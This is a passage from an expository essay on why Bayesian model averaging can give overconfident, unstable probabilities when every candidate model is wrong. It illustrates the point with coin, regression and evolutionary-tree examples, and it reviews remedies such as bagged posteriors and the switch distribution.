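Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also replaced the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a 42% chance. This model is closer to the truth than the 0.6 model, by 0.0074 in log score per toss, so its probability will eventually approach 1. But each toss moves the log odds by about 0.36, so the sample must be much larger than (0.364/0.0074)², or about 2,400 tosses, before the better model reliably leads. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". At 1,000 tosses, the worse model has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets and the better model does in about 59%, which leaves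 about 26% inconclusive. The worse model gets a probability above 0.99 more than 1% of the time at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

This happens only when the two models err in opposite directions. If the candidates are 0.40 and 0.42, the better one still leads by 0.0074 per toss, because 0.40 and 0.60 are equally far from 0.5. But the two models now give nearly the same probability to each outcome, so a toss moves the log odds by only about 0.04, and a few hundred tosses are enough to identify the better model.

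### The good, the bad and the ugly

Yang and Zhu found that when two models are equally right or equally wrong, their posterior probabilities can behave in three ways as the data accumulate. In the "good" kind of behaviour, each model's posterior probability settles at a sensible value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the coin is fair, one model has a uniform prior for θ from 0.4 to 0.6, and the other has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The probability of the narrower model tends to 5/6, because its prior density at 0.5 is five times as high. This behaviour requires models that are identical or overlap around the best-fitting value, and scientists seldom compare such models.

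In the "bad" kind, the probability never settles, and large datasets from the same source can give any value. Yang and Zhu's example is a set of weighing errors from an accurate balance, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One model assumes that the balance has a negative bias of unknown size, and the other a positive bias. Each fits best as its bias shrinks to zero, where the two models are identical. In large datasets, the probability of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one of the models has a probability above 0.99 in about 2% of datasets. If both models assume a variance of 1/9 instead of 1, that share rises to about 44%, because overstating the precision of the measurements makes chance variation look like strong evidence.

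The coin with candidates 0.4 and 0.6 shows the "ugly" kind, in which each model's probability ends up near 0 in half of all datasets and near 1 in the other half. This occurs when two models are equally wrong but make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values. It can occur even when the models have unknown parameters. If the data have variance 1, for example, models with variances of 4 and 0.387 are equally wrong, even if both means are free parameters. When Yang and Zhu moved the larger variance from 4 to 3.33, slightly closer to the truth, the model with variance 0.387 became the worse one, but it still had a probability above 0.99 in 5% of datasets with 100 observations.

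They regard the bad kind as less serious because an analyst who checked the estimated bias would find it close to zero under both models and see that the models describe the balance in the same way. The same check would not reconcile the 0.4 and 0.6 models.

### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were mainly concerned with evolutionary trees, diagrams of which species share more recent ancestors. Biologists infer these trees from DNA, treating each position, or site, in the aligned sequences as an observation. Each candidate model combines a tree with an evolutionary model, which describes how DNA changes along the branches. Biologists want to know the tree, but an error in the evolutionary model makes every candidate wrong.

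Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees often report very high probabilities. The first, in 1996, gave a probability of 0.9999 to one tree for five species of great apes, using only 739 sites. Researchers now commonly print a probability on a tree only if it is below 100%, because most are 100%. Some of these highly probable trees must be wrong, since protein sequences and the DNA that encodes them can yield conflicting trees for the same species. *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) compared posterior probabilities with bootstrap support, the share of randomly resampled datasets that produce the same grouping of species. The posterior probability reached 100% where bootstrap support was only about 80%.

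To find out whether ties could explain this, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species whose lineages had all split at the same moment, a pattern called a star tree. They then compared the three trees that sort the species into two pairs joined by an internal branch. The data favour none of the three. The simulated DNA changed faster at some sites than at others, but the analysis assumed one rate for all sites. Because of this error, each tree fits best with an internal branch slightly longer than zero (0.010 changes per site). The three trees are therefore equally wrong and make different predictions, which is the ugly case. In a further simulation, analysed with the same error about rates, one of the three trees was true but had an internal branch of only 0.002 changes per site. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 datasets at each length.

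| Sites | Star tree true: one of the three trees above 0.99 | Short branch true: a wrong tree above 0.99 | Short branch true: the right tree below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 77.3% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |

If the probabilities were accurate, fewer than 1% of datasets would give a wrong tree a probability above 0.99. At 10,000 sites, one dataset in six did. With more data, the short-branch problem got worse before it got better, and the star-tree problem got steadily worse.

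Earlier work on this "star-tree paradox" used the correct evolutionary model. The best-fitting internal branch then has length zero in all three trees, so the trees coincide and the behaviour is only bad. The simulations with the wrong evolutionary model are closer to practice, and they give reason to distrust high probabilities for real trees when an internal branch is short. They do not show how many published trees are wrong, which depends on how short real branches are and how large the errors in real evolutionary models are.

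### What makes a Bayes factor unstable

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculated how much the log Bayes factor between two regressions varies from one dataset to another. Both regressions may be wrong, and both assume the same known error variance, σ². Let σ\*² be the true error variance and r the ratio σ\*²/σ². Then

Var(ln BF) = r × Σ (μ̂1ᵢ − μ̂2ᵢ)²/σ² + r² × D/2.

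Here μ̂1ᵢ and μ̂2ᵢ are the closest each model can come to the true mean of observation i, and the sum runs over all observations. D measures the flexibility the two models do not share, which is roughly the number of explanatory variables that appear in only one of them, with correlated variables counted only in part.

The formula gives the same standard deviation as before, √n, for the models N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) with data from N(3.4, 1). These models have no coefficients to estimate, so D is zero. Their predictions differ by 1 for every observation and r is 1, so the variance is n. If the data had a variance of 4 and the models still assumed 1, the standard deviation would double. Under the formula, the Bayes factor is unstable when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in a way the other is not, and when both underestimate the noise.

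The distance from the models to the truth does not appear in the formula, though models that are far from the truth can differ more from each other. Oelrich and colleagues conclude that long lists of regressions with most of their variables in common should be less prone to this overconfidence. The risk is greatest with a short list of very different models. This complicates Draper's advice to "stake out the corners in the model space" so that the average reflects the full range of uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues agree with the advice if the analyst can fill in the space between the corners with many models, but few analysts can.

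Oelrich and colleagues then reanalysed two influential studies. In one, published in 2007, the economists Frank Smets and Raf Wouters modelled seven US economic time series. Most of the models that central banks use for policy start from theirs. Smets and Wouters compared the basic version with eight variants that fix some of its parameters. One variant, M3, had a posterior probability of 0.99, but they carried on with the basic version, which had a probability of 0.01, and did not comment on the result. Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of the original series to make 1,000 alternative datasets, and recomputed the probabilities for each. In 35% of the datasets, one model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models did so across the datasets. Another variant, M7, had a probability above 0.9 in a large fraction of them.

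The nine versions look similar because the variants only fix parameters that the basic version leaves free. With several outcomes, instability can still arise if the models differ in some combination of outcomes whose real variation they underestimate, even though the formula for a single outcome might suggest little instability. An earlier study of a related model found that a joint measure of forecasting performance depended almost entirely on errors in forecasting employment, which matters little to central banks.

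The other study used brain scans to find where the sound of speech enters a network of three brain regions. The original analysis gave a rounded probability of 1.00 to a region towards the back of the temporal lobe. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 people in the study 10,000 times. Most resamples still strongly favoured that region, but a noticeable share gave conclusive evidence for a region further forward. Few gave weak evidence. These proportions are approximate, because resampled datasets are a substitute for new experiments and blocks of a time series don't join perfectly. Even so, if a modest change in the data can move a probability of 0.99 to another model, that probability is little help in judging which model is better.

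### Is the analyst to blame?

One reply is that Bayes' theorem worked correctly, but the analyst made a mistake by leaving a fair coin off the list of candidate models. Yang and Zhu take this position seriously. On this view, they describe the high confidence in one wrong model as a consequence of "user error" that a large sample makes worse.

The charge is harder to sustain with trees. Biologists have spent three decades improving their evolutionary models, and *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* (2019) still describes all of them as misspecified, because the processes that generate DNA sequences are so complicated. The improvements do help. *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous and partitioned models* (2026) deals with lineages on long branches, where the same DNA change can occur twice independently. Poorly fitting models treat the two changes as one change in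 a shared ancestor, and so group unrelated lineages together. Richer models are less prone to this error. But in the star-tree simulation, even the correct evolutionary model would only change the behaviour from ugly to bad, as long as the star tree was missing from the candidates.

A list of models can cover every answer to the scientific question and still leave out the true model, as with the linked genes and the Roman mints. Franssen (2025), in a contributed discussion of a paper on missing data, simulated 1,000 observations of an outcome that depended on only one of two variables. The candidates were all four subsets of the two variables, including the right one. Some values were missing, and the method filled them in from a distribution that did not match the real one. The posterior probability was 99.78% for the subset with both variables and 0.22% for the right subset.

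The problem remains when a language model writes the candidate models, as in a recent method called Large Language Bayes. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them, and that the weight can concentrate on a single wrong one.

### Would a check of fit catch it?

A posterior predictive check of the winning model would expose the problem after 1,000 tosses, when the 0.6 model predicts about 600 heads, give or take 15, and a fair coin produces about 500. After 100 tosses the check often misses the problem, although one model's probability may already be extreme. In 27% of such datasets, heads or tails lead by at least 12, which gives one model a probability above 0.99. If 56 tosses land heads, the 0.6 model has a probability of 0.992, but the result is less than one standard deviation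 from the 60 heads it predicts.

Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026), in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, propose a check of the Bayes factor. The analyst simulates new datasets from each fitted model, computes the Bayes factor for each dataset, and sees whether the observed value is typical of either model. For 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model would produce log odds of about 81 in its own favour, with a standard deviation of 13, and the 0.4 model would produce about −81 on the same scale, with the same standard deviation. A fair coin gives log odds of about 0, also with a standard deviation of 13, so the observed value would be atypical of both models. Egidi and Ntzoufras prove that their expected Bayes factor identifies the true model in large samples, but the proof assumes that one of the two candidates is true. When two wrong models are tied, the method can at best give the analyst a warning. *Simulations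 in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a similar "meta-uncertainty" framework, which uses simulations from the candidates and from the fitted models to judge whether a model comparison would replicate.

Checks of fit do find errors in studies of evolution. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* (2026) applied several to an analysis of horseflies. The estimates of all the parameters looked well calibrated, meaning that analysing simulated data recovered the values used to generate them. However, trees simulated from the fitted model had different branch lengths from the estimated trees, which exposed a poor assumption about how lineages split. Yang and Zhu expect a rigorous test of each candidate to reject all of them in the ugly case. Rejecting them all is correct, but it leaves the biologist with no tree and no way to tell a spurious posterior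 probability of 0.99 from a sound one, since an error in the shared evolutionary model counts against every tree.

In *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty*, René and Longtin (2024) expect every candidate to be wrong and experimental conditions to vary between laboratories, so they reject a model only if another predicts reproducibly better. They calibrated this rule on more than 24,000 simulated experiments. In one example, they compared four models of a lobster neuron after deliberately leaving out the fifth, which had generated the data. For a fair coin, models that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6 have equal expected scores, so a rule of this kind should keep both. The surviving models have no weights, which René and Longtin prefer because each model can then be interpreted separately.

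### Would adding the missing model cure it?

Adding a model with θ = 0.5 to the list solves the problem for the fair coin. Its log odds against each of the other models grow by an average of 0.0204 per toss, reaching about 20 after 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 6. But if the true chance of heads is 0.55, the 0.5 and 0.6 models are almost exactly tied and the problem returns. For independent tosses, a single model in which θ can take any value solves the problem completely.

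The corresponding step for trees is to give the star tree some prior probability. Yang and Zhu accept that this resolves the original paradox, but object that a simultaneous split into several lineages may be biologically implausible and that the answer becomes extremely sensitive to the prior. Their simulation also suggests a more basic problem. Under the wrong evolutionary model, the three candidate trees fit best with an internal branch longer than zero, so all three are closer to the data-generating process than a star tree with the same evolutionary model. With enough data, BMA would reject the star tree even though it is the true tree, and would still favor one of the other three at random.

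The objection about plausibility may be too strong. *Generalizing Bayesian phylogenetics to infer shared evolutionary events* (2022) gave prior probability to trees in which one lineage splits into several or several lineages split at once. For two groups of Philippine geckos, the posterior probability that every split was independent and two-way was less than 0.00003. This supports the wider list of candidates, but it is also an extreme probability from an evolutionary model that is presumably wrong.

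Another proposal is to make the prior favour shorter internal branches as the dataset grows. *Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, the introduction to a 2008 journal issue, describes improved results from new priors on branch lengths. Yang had worked on this approach, but he and Zhu call it non-Bayesian because a prior should not depend on how much data the analyst will collect.

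Switching to non-Bayesian methods does not remove the problem either. *Performance of Topology Tests under Extreme Selection Bias* (2023) tried several non-Bayesian tests on data from a star tree, for which all 10,395 possible two-way trees are equally correct. Each test produces a set of trees that it does not reject, which should contain the correct ones. Some tests did this very reliably, but the AU test had a coverage of only 11%.

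### Averaging over resampled data

A lower learning rate would only delay the extreme probabilities, as it does with the eight normal distributions. With a rate of 0.1, the log odds between the tied coin models would still typically reach 40 after a million tosses. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) studied a method that changes the data instead. The analyst draws M observations at random from the N in the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then computes the posterior model probabilities from this new dataset, repeats the process about 100 times and averages the probabilities. Biologists first tried this on evolutionary trees in 2002 and 2003, and the statistician Peter Bühlmann later named it BayesBag.

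Suppose 1,000 tosses of the fair coin give 516 heads and 484 tails. The ordinary posterior odds for the 0.6 model are 1.5³², or about 430,000 to 1. If the analyst resamples 1,000 tosses from these data, heads lead by about 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 32, so tails lead in about one resample in six. The posterior probability of the 0.6 model, averaged over the resamples, is about 0.84. With resamples of 178 tosses, it is about 0.66.

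A companion paper, *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023), justifies the averaging with Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. The analyst averages over datasets that could plausibly have occurred, rather than relying only on the observed one.

Suppose two wrong models are close competitors. Let e be the better model's expected lead in log odds, divided by the standard deviation of that lead. Let c be M/N, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Huggins and Miller proved that, in large samples, the ordinary posterior gives the better model a probability near 1 in a fraction Φ(e) of datasets and near 0 in the rest. The bagged probability is Φ(√c × W), where W varies between datasets with mean e and standard deviation 1.

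When the models tie exactly, e is zero. If M equals N, the bagged probability is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which Yang and Zhu would call "bad" instead of "ugly". If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, it tends to 1/2. When e is 2, the ordinary posterior is almost certain of the worse model in about one dataset in 50. The bagged probability of the better model falls below 0.1 far less often, in 7 datasets per 100,000 according to Huggins and Miller, although their formula with M = N gives about 1 in 2,000.

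"Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors" recommends averaging the posterior over bootstrap resamples of size M = N^0.95 by default, where N is the number of observations, and M = N^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. In simulated regressions where the models assumed a curved relationship was straight, two different pairs of variables fitted equally well. With large samples, the ordinary posterior settled on one pair or the other at random, while bagging with the smaller resamples gave much more stable results. When one candidate was true, bagging with M = N^0.95 did little harm, moving the probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

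Their test on real trees used 10,605 DNA sites from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They fitted several evolutionary models. JC, HKY and GTR are models for DNA, and JC is the simplest of the three. A further model used the proteins that the DNA encodes. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees with 99% of the posterior probability, and they measured how much probability two such sets had in common. The ranges for bagging are 80% confidence intervals.

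| Comparison | Overlap, ordinary posterior | Overlap, bagged posterior (M = N) |
|---|---|---|
| JC and GTR | 0% | 38–51% |
| HKY and GTR | 29% | 38–50% |
| GTR and the protein model | 0% | 9–16% |
| HKY and the protein model | 56% | 32–42% |
| JC on each half of the data | 0% | 21–32% |
| GTR on each half of the data | 38% | 36–44% |
| Protein model on each half of the data | 0% | 0.3–1.5% |

Bagging removed most of the flat contradictions, but it did not help in every comparison, and the two halves of the protein data still disagreed almost completely. Nobody knows the true whale tree for certain, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. A method that gave every tree the same probability would be perfectly consistent, so Huggins and Miller also checked that the bagged posteriors had not become too vague. Under the most flexible DNA model, the ordinary posterior's 99% set contained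 two trees, and the bagged posterior still gave those two 56–66% of the probability.

The main drawback of bagging is computing time. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) reports that 50 bagged fits of one model took 23.2 minutes, compared with 28.5 seconds for a single fit, although separate computers can run the fits at the same time. For a regression with an exact formula, bagging took only 0.09 seconds. *Variational bagging* (2025) reduces computing time by averaging fast approximations to the posterior, but only for the parameters within a model, not for choosing between models. The theory also assumes independent observations. If a machine produces streaks, resampling single tosses would break them up, and the resampled totals would vary too little.

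Bagging also does not stop BMA from converging on the closest wrong model. In the example with eight normal distributions, bagging with M = N lowers the probability of N(3, 1) to about 0.84 after 100 observations that average exactly 3.4, but the bagged probability is above 0.999 after 1,000 observations with the same average.

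## Whether the average can be justified when no candidate is true

Bagging makes posterior model probabilities less extreme, but it is still unclear what a probability of 0.84 could mean for a model known to be false. On the usual interpretation, a model's probability is the analyst's degree of belief that the model is true. A biologist who knows that the evolutionary model behind every candidate tree is wrong has no such belief in any of them. Some statisticians and philosophers conclude that BMA's weights are then meaningless.

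### The argument for a prior of zero

If a model's probability is a degree of belief in its truth, and the analyst is sure that no listed model is true, then the weights are undefined. Vassend (2018) derives this from the laws of probability in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*. Anything the analyst is sure of has a probability of 1, so "M1 is false" has a probability of 1 and M1 has a probability of 0. The same holds for every other model on the list, so Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero whatever the data are.

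The second premise is often plainly true. Meteorologists estimate a tropical storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum pressure with a formula that has two adjustable constants. The derivation relies on physically impossible simplifications, so no choice of constants makes the formula true. Linguists draw family trees of languages as if one language split into two in an instant and the two never influenced each other again. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, in the social sciences, an analyst with a moderate amount of data could often reject any model now in use. They add that since most statisticians do not believe their models, their prior belief in the whole set of candidates is "not 1 but 0".

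Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, presents the problem as three statements that cannot all hold: (1) a hypothesis has a positive probability, which is someone's degree of belief that it is true; (2) the hypothesis belongs to a statistical model that also contains its alternatives; and (3) that model is a strong idealization that the analyst knows or suspects is false. The last two describe how scientists work, so Sprenger gives up the first. Most defences of the weights also give it up, and so need another interpretation of the probabilities.

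Two simple fixes do not solve this problem. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder proposed in 2013 that analysts report odds between models instead of probabilities, since odds leave open whether any model is true. Vassend objects that it is just as unclear what odds of 5 to 1 for one model over another could mean if neither is true. Sprenger argues that adding "none of the above" to the list does not help either, because an analyst who is sure that the listed models are false would have to give the new entry all the probability, still leaving the others with none.

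### Supposing that the list is complete

Sprenger proposes reading every probability in the analysis as conditional on the supposition that one of the listed models describes the system fully and correctly. For the coin that gave fifteen heads and then five tails, M2's probability of 0.76 is then how strongly the analyst would believe in M2 if the coin had to be either fair or biased by a fixed, unknown amount. An analyst can accept that number while being certain that the coin changed partway through. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described people arguing about "if H, will E?" as adding H hypothetically to what they know. Sprenger also lets the supposition override what the person knows.

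This answers the charge of incoherence by making the M-closed assumption an explicit condition. But the averaged forecast is subject to the same condition. Sprenger gives the example of several economic models that each assign a probability to Italy's economy growing for three years in a row under some policy. Their weighted average is the probability an economist would give to that growth if one of the models were right. To form an actual belief, the economist must still correct the number for what the models leave out, just as an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone must allow for air resistance. Sprenger warns against adopting a model's output as one's own belief without this step.

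Dropping the assumption that one of the candidates is true can matter more than the rest of the analysis. Suppose a fair coin gives 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the candidates are a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, with equal prior probabilities. The odds are then about 430,000 to 1 for the 60% model. These odds are correct if the coin has to be one of the two, but they are a terrible basis for a bet on the next toss, because the average puts the chance of heads at almost 60% when it is really 50%.

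Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, argues that Sprenger conflates two kinds of supposition. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" keeps the known fact that someone shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" drops that fact and is much less plausible. The same evidence can be probable under one kind of supposition and improbable under the other. If humans did not cause the recent warming, something else did, so climate scientists should expect signs of another cause, such as a brighter sun. If humans had not caused the warming, it would not have happened, and there would be no such signs.

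Dethier holds that an ordinary conditional probability uses the first kind of supposition, which adds what is supposed to what one already knows. If the analyst knows that the model is false, this produces a contradiction. Sprenger therefore needs the second kind, and the weights become the beliefs that someone would have in worlds that do not exist. Dethier sees no clear reason why those beliefs should bear on hypotheses about this world. Dethier also suggests that Sprenger may not need the argument, because relying on a model is justified by how well it matches its particular target. For BMA, that would mean looking at how well the average forecasts, and supposing that a candidate is true cannot show that.

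### The probability of being closest to the truth

Vassend instead interprets a model's probability as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of the models on the list. The argument for zero priors then fails, because at least one model on a finite list must be closest, even if all are false. Steel similarly treats the priors as beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the data-generating process, and so sees little additional difficulty in using BMA when no candidate is true.

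Vassend argues that this reading and Sprenger's are two versions of the same idea. We can judge what would hold if one of the models were true by considering the possible world most like ours where one of them is true. A ranking of worlds by similarity to ours also gives a ranking of the models by closeness to the truth, and vice versa.

The difficulty comes in updating on data. Bayes' theorem multiplies a model's prior by the probability of the data if that model were true, but the statement "M1 is the closest model" gives no probability to the data. Vassend therefore rejects the simpler idea of replacing each model with such a statement. In Vassend's version, the probability still belongs to the model itself, and only its interpretation changes. But the usual calculation can still give the wrong probability that a model is closest. The 60% model is closer to the truth than the 40% model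 if the true chance of heads is above 0.5. After 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, an analyst who started with a uniform prior for that chance should give this a probability of 0.84, which is also the bagged probability in this example, but the posterior probability of the 60% model is 0.999998.

Vassend does not claim that the standard formula still holds under a new interpretation of probability. The usual arguments for updating by Bayes' theorem depend on the usual interpretation, and Vassend notes that a new one might justify a different rule. For the coin, the better answer of 0.84 came from a larger model, in which the chance of heads can take any value. An analyst who had such a model would have little need to average the two wrong ones.

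Which model is "closest" also depends on how distance is measured, and the right measure depends on what the model is for. Suppose that meteorologists use a straight line for the relationship between pressure and wind speed, although they know that the true curve is not straight and that wind speed changes only gradually with pressure. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms needs a line whose largest error is small, which rules out some very steep lines. If the goal were instead a line that is exactly right at some pressure, any line that crosses the curve would do. Steep lines would be more likely to cross it, so the same knowledge would lead to the opposite prior. Vassend concludes that rational probabilities for false models depend partly on goals, whereas in standard Bayesian theory goals matter only later, when the analyst chooses an action.

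BMA's weights do not depend on what the forecast is for. This does no harm if the true model is among the candidates, because the true model is best for every purpose. But among bad models, the best one for one purpose may be the worst for another, and this is a serious problem for BMA. Suppose the measurements in the example with recording errors are instead a river's daily level relative to its usual height, and the 1% of values at 10 are real floods. The candidates are again N(0, 1) and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

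| Distribution | Chance that the level is within 1 of its usual height | Chance that it is more than 5 above |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 68% | 1% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 68% | 0.00003% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 38% | 0.6% |

A ferry company planning for ordinary days should use the first candidate, and an engineer designing a flood wall should use the second. With enough data, BMA gives nearly all the weight to the second for both. The ferry company could start with a prior that strongly favours the first, but the data would eventually outweigh it.

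### Using the weights without believing in them

Perhaps the weights need no interpretation if they only serve to produce good forecasts. Steel quotes two writers in support of using BMA this way. The econometrician Wright wrote in 2008 that even someone who rejects the Bayesian view of probability can treat BMA as one of several "pragmatic devices" for forecasting. Edward George argued in 1999 that BMA suits problems in which every candidate is wrong. He reasoned that averaging gives a richer class of models than the candidates alone, so "BMA can better approximate models outside the model class".

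George's argument is right about averages in general, but whether it applies to BMA depends on the sample size. With the eight normal distributions, BMA's weights came close to the best mixture only in a very small sample. Steel also welcomes theorems that extend BMA's consistency to candidate lists that omit the true model. Those theorems are hard to reconcile with George's defence, because if the weight always settles on one model, no mixture remains to approximate the true model.

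Gelman and Shalizi think the whole approach is mistaken as an account of how scientists learn. They compare Bayesian software to an agent acting for a client whose views it does not share. The software calculates as if one candidate were exactly true, but the statistician running it does not believe this. The software's calculations cannot reveal this mismatch, because they give zero probability to any data that would lead it away from the truth. The statistician therefore has to check the fitted model against the data by other means, such as graphs and simulated datasets.

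One of their examples is a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. Gelman and Gary King first fitted the usual model, in which redrawing shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model did not fit, so they let the effect depend on the existing bias. With the new model, they found that redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias favoured. They did not calculate a probability for either model, and before the graph they had no second model to compare.

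When two models are both plausible, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that contains both. For example, political scientists have used data from Norway and Sweden to compare two theories of voting. In one, people vote for the party closest to their own position. In the other, they vote for a party on their side of the issues, and the further the party is from the centre the better. Instead of giving the theories probabilities of 40% and 60%, Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model that includes both effects. They acknowledge that a model broad enough to include everything compatible with prior knowledge would be unmanageable.

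In a footnote, they concede that posterior model probabilities can still be useful for prediction if nobody takes them too seriously. The astronomer David Hogg pressed them on this in an exchange that Gelman published as *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*. Hogg agreed that no model is true, but argued that if a scientist's job is to encode the data compactly, averaging by Bayes' theorem gives "the best possible result". Gelman replied that averaging can work but isn't guaranteed to, because the weights depend on features of the priors that the data cannot test, such as the exact width of a very wide prior. Hogg accepted this and said it was partly why he compared models by how well they predicted observations left out of the fitting.

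### A guarantee for any data

Hogg's point about encoding has an exact version, which holds for any data and requires no belief in any model. Suppose that an analyst uses BMA to forecast a series of observations one at a time, updating the weights after each. Before observation xᵢ, the weight on model Mk is

wk = p(Mk) p(x1, …, xᵢ₋₁ | Mk) / p(x1, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the denominator is the same sum over the listed models as in Bayes' theorem. Multiplying each weight by the model's forecast of xᵢ and adding up gives the averaged forecast, which simplifies to p(x1, …, xᵢ) / p(x1, …, xᵢ₋₁). When the analyst multiplies these forecasts together over the whole series, each numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is p(D), the probability that BMA gave to all the data, which is the sum of p(Mk) p(D | Mk) over the listed models.

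No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. For every model Mj, therefore, p(D) ≥ p(Mj) p(D | Mj), and taking logarithms gives

ln p(D) ≥ ln p(D | Mj) − ln [1 / p(Mj)].

BMA's total log score on data D is ln p(D), and the total for model Mj is ln p(D | Mj). BMA can therefore trail the best single model by at most the negative log of that model's prior probability. It also cannot beat the best model's total, because p(D) is a weighted average of the models' p(D | Mj) and an average is never larger than its largest member. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) emphasize in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* that both limits hold whatever the data are.

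With eight models and equal priors, BMA's total log score can fall at most ln 8 = 2.08 behind that of the best candidate, however long the series. Over a thousand observations, this is about 0.002 per observation. For the fifteen heads and five tails, BMA with equal priors scored −13.12, which is 0.42 behind M2 and within the two-model limit of ln 2 = 0.69. The limit holds even though neither M1 nor M2 allowed for a coin that changes.

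The analyst can then read a prior probability as a limit on how far they are willing to fall behind a model that turns out to forecast best. The argument for zero does not apply to priors read this way. An analyst could give one favoured model a prior of 1/2 and seven others 1/14 each without believing that any of them is true. The average would then trail the favourite by at most 0.69 and any of the others by at most 2.64.

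The guarantee is weaker for long lists of models. For the two trillion regressions on economic growth, with equal priors, the limit is 28.4, or 0.39 for each of the 72 countries, which is a large loss. A model's total also includes the loss from learning its parameters from a given prior, so a good model with a bad prior may not have the lowest total.

Gelman and Shalizi point out that guarantees of this kind apply only to data already observed, not to future cases. For Draper's six O-ring models with equal priors, BMA's total log score over the 138 recorded joints is within 1.79 of the best model's, but this doesn't help forecast what happens at 31°F.

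The guarantee also compares BMA only with single models, and a mixture can be much closer to the truth. If a fair coin is tossed a million times and heads lead by 1,000, BMA with the 40% and 60% models does almost exactly as well as the 60% model, as the guarantee requires. Someone who gave the two models equal weight throughout would have forecast 0.5 each time and finished about 20,200 ahead of BMA in log score. Hogg's "best possible result" is therefore too strong. BMA encodes the data almost as compactly as the best model on the list, but other combinations of the same models may do far better.

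The guarantee applies only to the log score. In the regressions with easy points, BMA had an excellent log score but estimated the regression line poorly. The guarantee also doesn't solve the ferry company's problem, because it compares models on all the data and the company cares about ordinary days.

### Slow to switch to a better model

A single model may also be a poor standard because the best model can change as data accumulate. A simple model often forecasts better at first because it has less to learn, and a more complex one forecasts better later. Van Erven and colleagues used the text of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* to show how much BMA can lose when the best model changes. Their simple model forecasts each character from the previous one, and their complex model uses the previous two. Both start with uniform priors over the probabilities they have to learn.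 If a text had 50 different characters, the simple model would need to learn what follows each character, and the complex model what follows each of 2,500 pairs.

For about the first 100,000 characters the simple model forecast better and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. A bit is the log score's unit when the logarithm has base 2. Over the next 210,000 characters the complex model forecast better by an average of 0.19 bits per character, and its total caught up at about character 310,000. BMA's weights depend on the totals, so until then it kept forecasting like the simple model. BMA's total was never more than one bit behind the better of the two, as the guarantee requires. An analyst who had switched models at character 100,000 would have been about 40,000 bits ahead of both models.

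The remedy is to apply the same inequality to a different list, in which each candidate is a strategy of the form "use the simple model up to character t, then the complex one", with one strategy for every t up to 310,000. With equal priors, the average over these strategies is at most log₂ 310,000, or about 18 bits, worse than the best of them, which is tiny compared with 40,000. The switch distribution of Van Erven and colleagues generalizes this to any number of switches among many models, and the running time of their algorithm is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models. They proved that, under conditions slightly stronger than the usual ones, the switch distribution still identifies the true model if one is on the list.

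Van Erven and colleagues' theory suggests that slow switching matters most when no candidate is true but increasingly complex candidates get closer and closer to the truth. For example, when a histogram is used to estimate a smooth distribution, the best number of bars keeps growing with the sample, so BMA is always late in shifting weight to histograms with more bars. They proved that in this problem the switch distribution approaches the truth at the fastest rate any method can guarantee, and that BMA does not.

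The loss can also be negligible. For the machine that repeats its previous result 52% of the time, we can compare a fair-coin model with one that has an unknown repetition rate and a uniform prior. The second model forecasts better after roughly 600 tosses, but its total log score catches up only after about 4,300 on average. An analyst who switched at the right moment would gain only about 2 in log score, because the second model has just one parameter to estimate. The lag on *Dorian Gray* caused such a large loss because the complex model had so many parameters.

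Iain Murray of the University of Edinburgh challenged the diagnosis in *Discussion on the paper*, a comment on Van Erven and colleagues' 2012 journal version. Murray points out that the complex model does worse on small samples even when the text comes from a model of that kind, so a missing true model is not the cause. He blames the uniform prior, which treats every pair of characters as unrelated to every other. The model therefore cannot use what it has learned from more common pairs to predict what follows a rare one.

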